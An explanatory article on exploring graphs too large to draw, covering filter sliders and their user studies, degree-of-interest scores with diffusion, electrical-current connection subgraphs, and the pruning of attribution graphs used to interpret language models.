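# Exploring graphs too large to display: filters, search and expansion, and the pruning of circuit graphs

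## What makes a graph too large to display, and what is a circuit graph?

A graph is a collection of items and the connections between pairs of them. Examples include road networks, citations between court cases and the dependencies inside a computer program. Many of these graphs have far too many items and connections to draw whole, so people use a filter, a search or a score to select the part they see. Researchers who study how language models work face the same problem. They build graphs of the steps by which a model arrives at an output, and software removes most of each graph before a person reads it.

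### Why a drawing of the whole fails

In a graph of a company's email, each employee is a *node*, and an *edge* runs from one employee to another if the first has written to the second. An edge can have a number called its *weight*, here the count of messages. Two employees with an edge between them are *neighbours*. The *degree* of a node is the number of edges that touch it, so a payroll officer who writes to everybody has a very high degree. A *path* is a chain of edges. If Ana wrote to Ben and Ben wrote to Carla, there is a path from Ana to Carla, even if those two have never exchanged a message. A *subgraph* is a selection of the nodes with some or all of the edges between them, such as the legal department and its internal mail.

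The usual picture of a graph is the node-link drawing, with dots for nodes and lines for edges. It works well for a dozen employees, but a graph of n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 499,500 for 1,000. Real graphs contain only a fraction of the possible edges, but even those quickly crowd the drawing. *How to Draw Graphs* (2014) shows a random graph of only 24 nodes, with an average degree of 12, that is already a tangle of the kind people in the field call a "hairball". Lines cross at points that are not nodes, and some cross at such narrow angles that a reader cannot tell which line continues where. Spacing the nodes evenly around a circle makes their positions predictable, but the result is still a hairball.

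Nodes of very high degree make things worse, since the payroll officer's lines run across everyone else's. Screen resolution is another limit. In 2009 van Ham and Perer, in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, worked with a graph of citations between US court cases that had over 300,000 nodes and 3.3 million edges. An ordinary high-definition display has about 2.1 million pixels, too few to give each citation its own pixel. Memory and bandwidth are also limits. A dataset of this kind sits on a central server, and van Ham and Perer ruled out copying it to every analyst's machine. Some devices could not compute the layout anyway.

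It is harder to say at what size a drawing stops being useful. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of 152 user studies of graph drawings, found that 124 reported the number of nodes but only 87 reported the number of edges, although edges cause most of the crossings. Only 28 studies used graphs with 1,000 edges or more. Those tended to be tests of tools built for dense graphs or attempts to show that node-link drawings fail at that size, so they are weak evidence about where the failure begins.

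### Who needs the whole graph

Some users want to see the global pattern. A social scientist may look for cliques in a large social network, or a software architect may use a program's internal calls to work out how it divides into parts. They need a view of the whole graph. If a drawing of every edge is useless to them, a summary by clusters may help, though van Ham and Perer warn that the meaning of such clusters is not always clear.

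Other users start from a single item. A fraud analyst investigating a suspicious bank account wants to understand the transactions around it. A programmer about to change a function wants to know what depends on it. Even if a screen could hold the full graph, most of it would be irrelevant to these users, who need a well-chosen neighbourhood of the item they started from.

There are three main ways of showing less:

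- A user can filter by a value, for example by hiding every edge that carries fewer than ten messages.
- Software can extract a subgraph by a score, such as one that combines a node's general importance with its distance from the node the user cares about.
- A user can search for one node, see a little of its surroundings, and expand from there by asking for hidden neighbours.

Each of these leaves out something in the data. The fraud analyst can go back to the records and check, but this is much harder with graphs of language models, because the connections are themselves estimates.

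### What a circuit graph is made of

A language model is a program that takes a text and scores every *token* in its vocabulary as the possible next piece of the text. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and its score is called a *logit*. The model computes these scores through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately.

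Neurons, the individual units of a model's MLPs, can be the nodes of a graph, but they are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units inside the model that are active on a recognisable kind of input or output, such as mentions of Texas, or contexts where the next word is likely to be "Austin". A *circuit* is a subgraph of features, or of other components, that someone proposes as the mechanism of a behaviour.

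The features come from a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate an MLP. It receives the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with an intermediate step that is easier to read. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as two equations:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature activations, h̃′ is the predicted output, f is a simple nonlinear function, and the W and b terms are numbers learned in training. The list z is very long (163,840 entries per layer in the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used), and training pushes nearly all entries to zero on any given input. The few features with activations above zero are the active features. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active and looks at which tokens it makes more or less likely.

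A widely copied way of joining such features into a graph comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the *attribution graph*, which covers a single prompt and traces the model's choice of next token back to the words of the prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- A token node stands for one token of the prompt, as the model first encodes it.
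- A feature node stands for one feature at one position where it is active, so a feature that is active at three positions has three nodes.
- An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. There is one for each combination of layer and position, as *CodeCircuit* (2026), a study that uses attribution graphs to judge model-written code, spells out.
- A logit node stands for one candidate next token. Hanna and Ameisen include enough candidates to cover 95 per cent of the model's probability, up to a maximum of ten.

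Not every circuit graph has all four kinds of node. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that reads both images and text, and its definition of the graph lists tokens, features and logits but no errors.

The errors are substantial. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. The error was about 11.5 per cent for a small 18-layer research model, and when the transcoder's predictions replaced all of that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Adding the errors back in makes the calculation match the original exactly, but only on the prompt being analysed. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones (they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it), so a reader who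 follows a path back to one can go no further.

An edge states how much one node directly adds to another. For a source feature s and a target t, the definition is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has strength 0.5. The edge is then 2. If a second feature has activation 3 and a connection of −0.2, its edge is −0.6, and the two together push the target to 1.4. Adding up all the incoming edges in this way gives the target's value before its activation function applies. The formula also explains why inactive features are absent from the graph by default: with an activation of zero, every edge out of them would be zero.

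The sums come out this neatly because researchers hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed at their values on the prompt. The attention patterns determine which positions in the text pass information to which others. Because they are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why.

The Dallas example shows what researchers hope to learn from a circuit graph. In an overview by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One path leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, then to features that promote saying "Austin", and then to the answer. The graph also contains shortcuts that run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. So the model seems to take the intermediate step and skip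 it at the same time, which the answer alone would not reveal.

### How large these graphs are

A circuit graph fits that description only after much of it has been removed. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features at each token position. A prompt of 20 tokens would have some 2,000 feature nodes, which form almost two million pairs. Many of those pairs cannot have an edge, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards in the text. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues write that the number of edges can "grow to the millions even for short prompts".

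Pruning removes the nodes and edges that influence the logits least. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, often leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The pruned graph is still far denser than the 24-node hairball, and Ameisen and colleagues say it is too much to interpret all at once. They built an interactive viewer for tracing paths through it, and they merge related features by hand into the groups shown in their paper's simplified diagrams.

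The size of a pruned graph depends heavily on the pruning threshold. For one short prompt about an acronym, Anthropic's graph had 236 nodes when the software kept 95 per cent of the influence, 55 at the default of 80 per cent, and 27 at 70 per cent. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports about 585 features in its denser graphs of Gemma-2-2B, at a setting of 70 per cent, and between 40 and 80 features at 40 per cent. One reason to prune hard is that annotating a single graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours, according to an estimate the paper cites.

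Circuit graphs are similar in size outside language models. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced single features in an image generator. For features on the image side of the model, the initial graphs had a median of about 10,000 nodes. Merging the copies of each feature at different positions reduced this to roughly 1,000 nodes, with several hundred thousand edges, and pruning then cut the number of edges by about a factor of ten.

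Even before pruning, a graph may be incomplete. Hanna and Ameisen compute edges for at most the 7,500 most influential features, reasoning that the rest are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Mazur and colleagues stop after 1,000 rounds of calculation, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. Memory therefore limits these graphs, as it limited the citation graph, but here some edges are never computed, so a reader can't go back to them.

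Like the fraud analyst, a person reading an attribution graph starts with one item of interest (the output token) and needs to understand what surrounds it. But while an edge in the bank's records stands for a payment that took place, an edge in an attribution graph is a quantity calculated in a substitute for the model, with attention held fixed. It is shown only if it scores above a threshold, which Ameisen and colleagues say they chose by hand to keep graphs readable. They describe the resulting circuits as only a partial description of the computation, and Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to be tested by intervening on the model itself. A path missing from the displayed graph may still be active in the model, and a path that stands out may do so because of what the software removed around it. What can a reader conclude from the part of a graph that is shown?

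## What happens to a graph when a user moves a filter slider?

A user can filter a graph by dragging a slider. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed such sliders in the early 1990s for ordinary tables of data. Graphs are harder to filter, because removing one node or edge can change how all the others connect.

### Dynamic queries

At that time, searching a database usually meant typing a command in a query language, which required some knowledge of how the database was organised. In 1992 Ahlberg, Williamson and Shneiderman, in *Dynamic Queries for Information Exploration*, described an alternative. In a *dynamic query*, each attribute of the data has its own slider, the screen shows all the items as a picture, and the picture changes while the slider moves. Their test program displayed the periodic table with six sliders for properties such as atomic mass and ionisation energy.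 Each slider set a maximum, and the program joined the six conditions by "and". An element turned red only if it was within all six limits, and the rest stayed light grey. (Sliders with two handles, which set a minimum and a maximum, came slightly later.)

The graph must update quickly as the slider moves. In *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking*, Shneiderman (1994) set a target of 100 milliseconds for each update and reported that delays of more than two or three tenths of a second were distracting. At the target speed, a user can try dozens of settings in a few seconds and undo any of them by dragging the slider back. The user can't enter an illegal query, so there are no error messages.

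Williamson and Shneiderman, in *The Dynamic HomeFinder*, applied the idea to homes for sale around Washington, DC, which appeared as dots on a map. They describe a professor moving to the area who wants a house with at least four bedrooms within five miles of her work. She sets the price limit at $140,000, about what such a house cost where she used to live, and nearly all the dots vanish. She drags the limit up to $220,000 and many come back. She has found a house to look at and learned what houses cost in the area.

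### The first experiments

Ahlberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the picture or the slider made the difference, so they built two more versions of the periodic-table program. One kept the picture but made users type in the limits. The other also replaced the picture with a text list of matching elements, and users got a printed periodic table to go with it. Eighteen chemistry students worked with all three versions. Their mean times, in seconds, were:

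| Task | Sliders, picture | Typing, picture | Typing, text list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an element by one property | 40.6 | 108.8 | 210.2 |
| Compare elements | 87.3 | 91.5 | 200.8 |
| Combine several properties | 111.0 | 225.2 | 187.8 |
| Find a trend | 60.4 | 81.4 | 126.8 |
| Find an exception to a trend | 95.9 | 202.5 | 367.9 |

The printed totals are 412 seconds with the slider and the picture, 710 with the picture alone and 1,094 with neither. The five slider times add up to 395, not 412, but the difference is too small to affect the ranking. Going by the totals, the picture saved about 384 seconds and the slider another 298. The slider made no significant difference for comparing elements or finding a trend. Ahlberg and colleagues suggest that many students already knew the trend from their courses and only had to confirm it.

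In the third task, the one most relevant to graphs, students had to spot when one element in a large red area turned grey. They found this so hard that some leaned back from the screen to see the whole table. The plain text list did at least as well as the picture with typed limits, because students could compare the length of the new line with the old one. If a single change is hard to see among about a hundred elements, it will probably be even harder to see among thousands of crossing edges.

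In the HomeFinder experiment, 18 psychology students searched 944 imaginary homes with sliders, with a program that accepted questions in English, and with printed lists. For a question such as "What is the address of the cheapest house with five or more bedrooms, a garage and air conditioning?", the sliders took 58 seconds on average, the printed lists 125 and the English-language program 145. The sliders had a similar lead when students looked for large homes that were unusually cheap. But the printed lists were fastest for finding the price of the cheapest apartment, at 31 seconds against 46 for the sliders, probably because one of the lists was in order of price. Williamson and Shneiderman claim a significant advantage for the sliders on four of the five tasks. Shneiderman later claimed it only for the three hardest, which fits the times better.

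These are good results for sliders, but they come from small groups of students and small datasets. In both studies, every item had a natural place on the screen, and hiding one did not change the others.

### When the items are nodes and edges

Hiding a node also hides all of its edges, because an edge needs a node at each end. Hiding an edge leaves both of its nodes visible but breaks every path that used it, which may split the graph into separate pieces.

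In an example graph of five employees, A to E, the weight of each edge measures how closely two of them work together: A–B 0.9, B–C 0.6, C–D 0.55, D–E 0.9 and A–C 0.3. A slider sets the threshold, and the software hides any edge whose weight is below it.

| Threshold | Edges left | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.30 | 5 | all five nodes together |
| above 0.30, up to 0.55 | 4 | all five nodes together |
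| above 0.55, up to 0.60 | 3 | A–B–C and D–E |
| above 0.60, up to 0.90 | 2 | A–B, C alone, D–E |
| above 0.90 | 0 | five single nodes |

At a threshold of 0.55 there is still a path from A to E. A user can drag the slider from 0.31 to 0.55 and see no change, but moving it to 0.65 splits the graph into three pieces, two pairs and C on its own. Filtering can create a false pattern in this way. C links the two pairs, but its two stronger edges fall just short of 0.65, so someone who sees only the picture at that threshold may take it for two pairs of close colleagues and an outsider.

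Now suppose the user resets the threshold to zero and filters by department instead, and the filter excludes C's department. C disappears with its three edges, leaving A–B and D–E. If the software also hides nodes without edges, as a user may well want in a large graph, this picture is identical to the one at a threshold of 0.65. A reader then needs the filter settings to tell whether C is missing because its connections are weak or because it works in another department.

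Filtering can also change where the remaining nodes appear. Nodes in a graph usually have no fixed position, so software computes their positions, often with a *force-directed layout*, which pulls connected nodes together and pushes the others apart. After filtering, the software can run the layout again or leave the nodes where they are. If it runs the layout again at 0.65, the two pairs move apart and C ends up on its own. The new drawing is tidier, but the user has to find each node again. If the nodes stay where they are, C remains between the two pairs, where the now-hidden edges had placed it. Its position may look odd, but it is a useful hint that edges used to connect these nodes.

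Crnovrsanin, Liao and colleagues (2011), in *Visual Recommendations for Network Navigation*, ran into the same trade-off in a tool that adds suggested nodes as the user moves through a network. Keeping the old nodes fixed led to too much clutter, while recalculating the whole layout at each step made users lose their place, so they designed a layout to avoid both problems. They present this as a design argument rather than an experimental result, but the problem seems real enough.

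### Deleting or fading

Software can remove the items that fail a filter from view, or keep them and mark the ones that pass. *Browsing Unix Directories With Dynamic Queries* (Liao, Osada and Shneiderman) compared these options on lists of computer files. One version put an asterisk beside each matching file. Another showed matches in dark blue and everything else in pale yellow. The third removed the files that did not match from the list. Eighteen people, most of them expert computer users, answered ten questions with each version.

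On lists of about 60 files, which took up two screens, the total times were 520 seconds with asterisks, 456 with colours and 339 with deletion. Deletion was faster than both alternatives by a statistically significant margin. On lists of about 30 files, which fitted on one screen, there was almost no significant difference. Deletion seems to have helped mainly by reducing scrolling and scanning. It gave no significant advantage on the three questions about the whole list, such as the average size of the files.

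I don't expect these numbers to carry over directly to graphs, where the problem is crossing lines rather than a second screen. Deletion removes those lines, which is often why people filter. Fading preserves more information. At 0.65, the edges B–C and C–D would still be visible as pale lines, so the user could see that C is connected to B and D. But with a hundred thousand pale lines, the graph would still be a tangle.

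One detail from the file experiment does seem useful for deciding when to redraw a graph. In the first version with deletion, the list grew and shrank while the slider was moving, and this "jumping" was so unpleasant that Liao and colleagues delayed the update until the user released the mouse button. Shneiderman describes a compromise in another program for tables, where a bar showing the number of matches changes continuously but the table updates only when the user releases the button. A graph tool could similarly show a running count of nodes and edges during the drag and redraw the graph at the end.

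### Filtering by a computed measure

The weights in the example were part of the data, but graph tools can also filter by scores they compute from the graph. *Centrality* scores, for example, measure how important a node is. The simplest is the node's degree. Another, *betweenness*, counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through the node (a path that ties with others for shortest counts as a fraction).

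SocialAction, a research tool for social networks, is built around such measures. The user picks one and the software ranks all the nodes by it, so the user can concentrate on the nodes at the extremes instead of hunting for important ones in a tangled drawing. NodeXL, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, offers similar measures and filters.

A computed measure can itself depend on the filter. In the full five-node graph, counting each edge as one step, C has a betweenness of 4, D has 3 and the others have 0. B has 0 because A can reach C directly. Setting the threshold to 0.55 hides only the weak edge A–C, so every path from A has to go through B. If the software recalculates betweenness, B's score rises from 0 to 3, and at a threshold of 0.65 all the scores are 0. If the software instead keeps the scores from the full graph, the ranking is stable but may make little sense next to the edges on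 the screen. Either method is defensible as long as the user knows which one the tool uses.

A filter on betweenness can also remove edges that a filter on weight would keep. If the user filters the full graph to nodes with a betweenness score of at least 3, the two strongest edges disappear and only C and D remain, joined by an edge of weight 0.55.

Perer and Shneiderman, in *Integrating Statistics and Visualization*, evaluated SocialAction through four long-term case studies, in which experts from different fields used it on their own data. This is much closer to real work than an hour of set questions in a laboratory, but case studies are not designed to separate the effect of the filters from that of the rankings, the drawings or the researchers' attention. They therefore support the claim that experts can find a use for such a tool more strongly than the claim that filtering by centrality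 is better than some other way of narrowing a graph.

### Seeing the effect in advance

Several filters joined by "and" can easily exclude everything. In *Tight Coupling*, Ahlberg and Truvé describe a film database with 1,838 titles, 5,468 actors and 1,463 directors. There are more than 10^15 possible queries, and nearly all of them return no films because most actors never worked with most directors.

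Their remedy is to adjust each control to the current result. Once the user has chosen Ingmar Bergman as director, the title slider contains only Bergman's films. The director slider keeps its full range until the user moves on to another control, so the user can still choose someone else. The other controls update only when the user releases the mouse, because early testers found it chaotic when everything moved at once.

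Ahlberg and Truvé tested adjusting controls on a Swedish employment database with eight people, four of them from employment agencies. Without the adjusting controls, people would quickly set four or five conditions, get an empty screen and not know which condition to relax. Some added more conditions, hoping to get more results. The adjusting controls mostly prevented this, and all eight people preferred them. But the controls also confused some people, who were unsure whether they or the system had moved a slider. Others looked for a profession in the wrong category and couldn't find it, whereas in the ordinary version they could find it and see that it belonged elsewhere. The study had only eight participants and focused on the kinds of error they made, so it helps identify problems but doesn't measure how common they are.

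Another approach is to show the size of the result before the user commits to it. *The Geometry of Browsing* describes *query previews*, which split a search into two phases. In the first, the user adjusts a few broad settings and watches the total count and the distribution of matching datasets change. The software takes these numbers from a summary table, so it doesn't have to search the datasets themselves. When the count is small enough, the user moves on to a detailed search.

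A slider can also include a small histogram showing how many items have each value. In the five-node graph, the bars at 0.55 and 0.6 would show the user that two edges are about to disappear, but not that removing them would split the graph. A graph tool would need to add something else to the slider to show that, perhaps a line plotting the number of separate pieces at each threshold.

Willett, Heer and Agrawala (2007), in *Scented Widgets*, tested whether cues on the controls help people explore. They built a version of the HomeFinder with histograms of San Francisco apartments, but their experiment used cues based on earlier users' activity. Twenty-eight students explored a chart of the US labour force from 1850 to 2000, looking for evidence for or against three claims. Small bars on the controls showed either how many earlier users had visited each view or how many comments they had left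 there, and a third condition had no bars. Willett and colleagues counted each student's relevant findings on views without earlier comments.

Over the whole experiment, the cues made no significant difference. Willett and colleagues then left out one of the three claims, which had offered fewer things to discover, and looked at each student's first 15-minute session separately. In those sessions, students averaged 4.1 discoveries with visit counts, 3.6 with comment counts and 1.9 without cues, though the result for comment counts narrowly missed significance. The effect disappeared in later sessions. I find this only suggestive, because the comparison has roughly six students per condition and the researchers excluded the claim after seeing the data. The students liked the cues, and 24 of the 28 ranked the version without them last, but one complained that she would rather explore without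 the influence of other people's browsing.

### What the user still has to know

All of these aids depend on the user moving the right slider. In the periodic-table and HomeFinder experiments, users could largely tell which slider to move from the questions, such as "the cheapest house with a garage". A person exploring an unfamiliar graph has no such guide. If an investigator filters a company's email by number of messages, the two messages that arranged a fraud are among the first removed. In 1994 Shneiderman listed how to choose sliders from a large set of attributes as an open question, and with rankings like SocialAction's, the user still has to choose among the measures.

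Sliders can easily express conditions joined by "and", but Williamson and Shneiderman admit that "or" and "not" are difficult. A user who wants edges that are either strong or recent can't get them by setting one slider for strength and another for date, because that returns only the edges that are both.

The slider's starting position also affects what the user sees first. If the five-node graph opens at 0.65, the user sees three separate groups and, with no reason to doubt them, may never drag the slider down to 0.55. It is plausible that people rarely question a default, but the slider experiments above don't test this. The researchers reset the controls before each question, gave people tasks that forced them to move a control, and never compared starting positions. Readers of a circuit graph have the same problem when they start from a pruning threshold that somebody else chose.

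Finally, a slider applies the same rule to the whole graph. If the fraud analyst with one suspicious account filters for large payments, the filter will hide a small transfer out of that account but keep every large payment between customers unrelated to the case. Lowering the threshold brings the small transfer back, along with all the other small transfers in the bank. The analyst needs a rule that is more lenient near the suspicious account than far from it, which the slider can't provide at any setting.

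## How can a score choose which part of a graph to show?

A rule that is more lenient near the suspicious account has to combine a node's general importance with its distance from the user's starting node. *Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) proposed such a rule for computer displays. At the time, a programmer might see a long program through a 24-line window, with little sign of where those lines fitted in.

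Furnas's model was a poster of the United States as a New Yorker sees it. Midtown Manhattan appears street by street, New Jersey is a patch of colour, and further west only a few landmarks appear, such as Chicago and the Rocky Mountains. People seem to remember many things this way. Furnas asked people in New Jersey and Texas to list ten states that a newly arrived child should know about. Both groups named major states such as New York and California, but the Texans also listed nearby Arkansas, and the New Jerseyans listed nearby Connecticut.

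### Importance minus distance

The *degree of interest* of an item x, for a user whose focus node is y, is

DOI(x | y) = API(x) − D(x, y)

API stands for "a priori importance", the importance of x regardless of what the user is doing, and D is the distance between x and y. Software can show a set number of the highest-scoring items or every item whose score reaches a threshold. Jakobsen and Hornbæk give a more general form in which any function, not just subtraction, may combine the two terms.

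Furnas worked the formula out for trees. A tree is a graph in which every node except one, the root, hangs from exactly one parent, like the folders on a computer. He assumed that nodes near the root matter most, so importance is minus the number of steps to the root, and the score becomes

DOI(x | y) = −(steps from x to the root + steps from x to y)

His example is a tree with a root, three children, nine grandchildren and 27 leaves, 40 nodes in all. The focus node is a leaf, three steps from the root and zero from itself, so it scores −3. Its parent also scores −3 (two steps from the root plus one from the focus), as does every other node on the path up to the root. A node off that path scores 2 points lower for each step it is from the path, because each step adds one to both distances.

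| Threshold | What stays visible | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | the focus node and its ancestors | 4 |
| −5 | also the nodes one step off that line | 10 |
| −7 | also the nodes two steps off it | 22 |
| −9 | the whole tree | 40 |

The visible part is always connected, because a parent never scores lower than its child. Any threshold that keeps a node therefore also keeps all its ancestors, up to the root.

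Furnas tested the −5 view on 20 people, using a botanical classification they were unlikely to know. They saw two places in the file and had to decide which came first. With two ordinary 22-line windows they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. With one ordinary window and one score-based view they were right 64 per cent of the time, and with two score-based views 75 per cent. He attributes the gain simply to the new view showing the structural information needed to answer the question. The test is therefore good evidence that the score helps people find their place in a tree, but it has little bearing on other tasks.

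### From trees to general graphs

A general graph has no root and no parents, so the path from the focus node to an important node can pass through unimportant ones. A threshold may then keep the important node but remove the nodes that connect it to the focus node. Van Ham and Perer had to deal with this when they adapted the score to graphs. They suggest measuring a node's importance by its degree or some value in the data, and its distance by the length of the shortest path to the focus node. Each edge e between nodes x and n can also have a weight, EI(e, x, n), which is higher for links the user is less interested in following. The length of a path is then the sum of its edges' weights.

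They also added a term for what the user typed into the search box. A lawyer who has just searched for "religion AND discrimination" has revealed an interest that should count for more than the single case she then picks as her focus node. With z for the search terms and UI for the user's interest in a node, the score is

DOI(x | y, z) = API(x) + UI(x, z) + D(x, y)

D now has a plus sign, so it must itself fall as the distance grows, for instance by 1 per step.

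This version still has the problem of important nodes behind unimportant ones. van Ham and Perer address it with *diffusion*, which lets a node inherit a fraction of its best neighbour's importance:

API_diff(x) = max( API(x), δ × max over neighbours n of [ API_diff(n) / EI(e, x, n) ] )

The diffusion factor δ is at least 0 and less than 1. The formula multiplies each neighbour's score by δ and divides it by the weight of the connecting edge. A node's score is the largest of these results or its own importance, whichever is greater. A neighbour's score may itself come from a node further away, so scores decrease gradually around a very important node. The formula requires only that edge weights be positive, but in practice they should also be larger than δ. If δ is 0.5 and an edge has a weight of 0.25, the two nodes at its ends would keep doubling each other's scores forever.

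The search term diffuses in the same way, and the final score is

DOI(x | y, z) = API_diff(x) + UI_diff(x, z) + D(x, y)

The software can compute the first term once for the whole graph. It recomputes the second after each new search and the third whenever the user picks another focus node.

To choose what to display, van Ham and Perer grow a connected subgraph F of at most S nodes outward from the focus node:

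1. Start with F empty and a list of candidates that contains only y.
2. Move the candidate with the highest score from the list into F.
3. Add that node's neighbours to the list, unless they are already there or in F.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until F has S nodes or the list is empty.

Every node after the first enters as a neighbour of one already in F, so the result is in one piece and always includes the focus node. The method is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best candidate available at each step and never reconsiders. van Ham and Perer put its running time at O(S log S), because it makes S selections from a sorted list and each takes time proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. This assumes that nodes have a moderate number of neighbours, since a court case with 3,600 citations would add up to 3,600 candidates at once. Comparing every possible connected subgraph of size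 S would find the best one, but would take far too long. (Software that builds attribution graphs for language models uses a similar greedy construction, starting from the output.)

### A six-node example

Suppose a graph has two arms leading away from the focus node y: y–a–c–f and y–b–d. Each step has a penalty of 1, and there is no search term.

| Node | Importance | Steps from y | Raw score | Importance after diffusion, δ = 0.5 | Score after diffusion |
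|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| f | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| d | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

A threshold of 1 on the raw score keeps a, c, f and d. It removes b, the only link to d, and even the focus node. The user sees a chain of three nodes and a disconnected fourth node, and cannot tell how either relates to y.

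Greedy growth to four nodes keeps the subgraph connected but misses d, the most important node. It starts with y and compares a (2) with b (0). After taking a, it compares b with c (1) and takes c, then takes f (1) ahead of b. The result is y, a, c and f, with a total raw score of 4. The subgraph y, a, b, d would have scored 8, but the procedure never adds b, so it never considers d.

With a diffusion factor of 0.5, b inherits half of d's importance. Its score rises from 0 to 3, and the procedure takes y, then b, then d, then a. Any factor above 0.25 would bring in d here. At 0.2, b would score only 0.6 and the result would again be y, a, c and f, which are connected but leave out d. Inherited importance also shrinks with distance. At a factor of 0.5, an importance of 8 falls to 4 after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three, so the procedure may not reach an important node that is further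 away.

Diffusion can also bring in dead-end nodes. If d had another neighbour g, with no importance and no other edges, g would inherit 4 from d and lose 3 for its distance. Its score would be 1, the same as the scores of c and f, which have importance of their own.

Growing to a fixed size also removes the need to guess a threshold. On the raw scores, a threshold of 1 leaves four nodes, a threshold of 2 leaves two, and a threshold of 3 leaves one. *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks* (Abello, Hadlak and colleagues, 2013) likewise recommends setting a budget of nodes and edges, because a budget fills the available space however unevenly the scores are spread.

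### Connecting two nodes

A fraud analyst may want to know how two suspicious accounts are related. The shortest path between them is a poor answer if it runs through the electricity company that both account holders pay.

Faloutsos, McCurley and Tomkins (2004), in *Fast Discovery of Connection Subgraphs*, look instead for a small subgraph that contains both nodes, s and t, and at most b others, and that best captures the relationship. They treat the graph as an electrical network. Each edge is a resistor whose conductance equals its weight, s is at 1 volt and t at 0, and the current on an edge from u to v is

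I(u, v) = C(u, v) × (V(u) − V(v))

where C is the conductance and V the voltage. At every other node, as much current flows out as flows in. The aim is to choose the subgraph that delivers the most current from s to t.

This alone doesn't deal with the electricity company. Its other customers are dead ends and carry no current, so the path through it looks as good as any other. Faloutsos and colleagues add a *universal sink*, an extra node at 0 volts with an edge to every other node. The conductance of that edge is α times the total conductance of the node's ordinary edges, and they set α to 1. The sink draws current away from the nodes. Nodes with many edges lose more, and so do long paths, because they lose current at every node along the way.

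The effect is large. Suppose that two employees are connected by three routes, all with edges of weight 1. One is a mutual friend who knows nobody else. Another is a chain of two people. The third is the payroll officer, who has 96 other contacts, each with no other edges. Faloutsos and colleagues draw a graph of this shape, and their formulas give these currents:

| Route | Steps | Amperes delivered, no sink | Amperes delivered, with sink |
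|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual friend | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chain of two people | 3 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| Payroll officer | 2 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

Their software then builds the display by repeatedly adding the path that delivers the most current per new node. This favors paths that share nodes with those already displayed.

Faloutsos and colleagues tried this on a graph of 15 million names from the web, with an edge between two names that appeared close together on a page. Displays of 20 nodes delivered between 79 and 99 per cent of the current on average, depending on the kind of people involved and the settings. The researchers measured these shares within a smaller candidate graph that a faster step had already extracted from the full one, so the percentages don't account for any connections lost in that step.

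The measure also depends on the quality of the edges. In one example, the software connected the mathematician Alan Turing to the actress Sharon Stone, most strongly through Kate Winslet, who had starred in a film about the Enigma cipher machine. Faloutsos and colleagues call the result sensible and revealing, but each of the three links shown from Turing is based on only one or two web pages.

### More than two nodes

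Tong and Faloutsos (2006), in *Center-piece Subgraphs*, extended the idea to any number of query nodes. Given several researchers in a co-author network, their method looks for a "center-piece", a person with direct or indirect connections to all or most of them, and a subgraph around that person. The user can choose how strict the connection requirement is. An "AND" query requires good connections to every query node, an "OR" query accepts a connection to any of them, and "softAND" lies in between. If one of five names was included by mistake, an "AND" query would still look for someone connected to all five.

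A degree-of-interest score can also have several focus nodes. The simplest extension adds up a node's distances to all of them, but this can leave a focus node out of the display. Suppose three focus nodes lie along a chain at positions 0, 1 and 10. Their total distances are 11, 10 and 19, so the third focus node scores worse than every other node on the chain.

May, Steiger and colleagues (2012), in *Using Signposts for Navigation in Large Graphs*, replace the sum with a formula based on closeness. For each focus node z they compute 1/(d(x, z) + 1), which is 1 at the focus node itself and falls towards 0 further away. They then combine the results:

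D(x) = ( Σ over focus nodes z of [ 1/(d(x, z) + 1) ]^p )^(1/p)

The exponent p determines whether the display favours the surroundings of each focus node or the area between them. If two focus nodes are four steps apart, the node halfway between them is two steps from each. A node on the far side of one focus node can be one step from it and five steps from the other.

| p | Halfway node | Node beside one focus node |
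|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.24 |

When p is very large, only the nearest focus node counts, and each focus node gets its own neighbourhood. May and colleagues prefer values of p below 1 because they consider the connection between the focus nodes at least as important as the nodes themselves.

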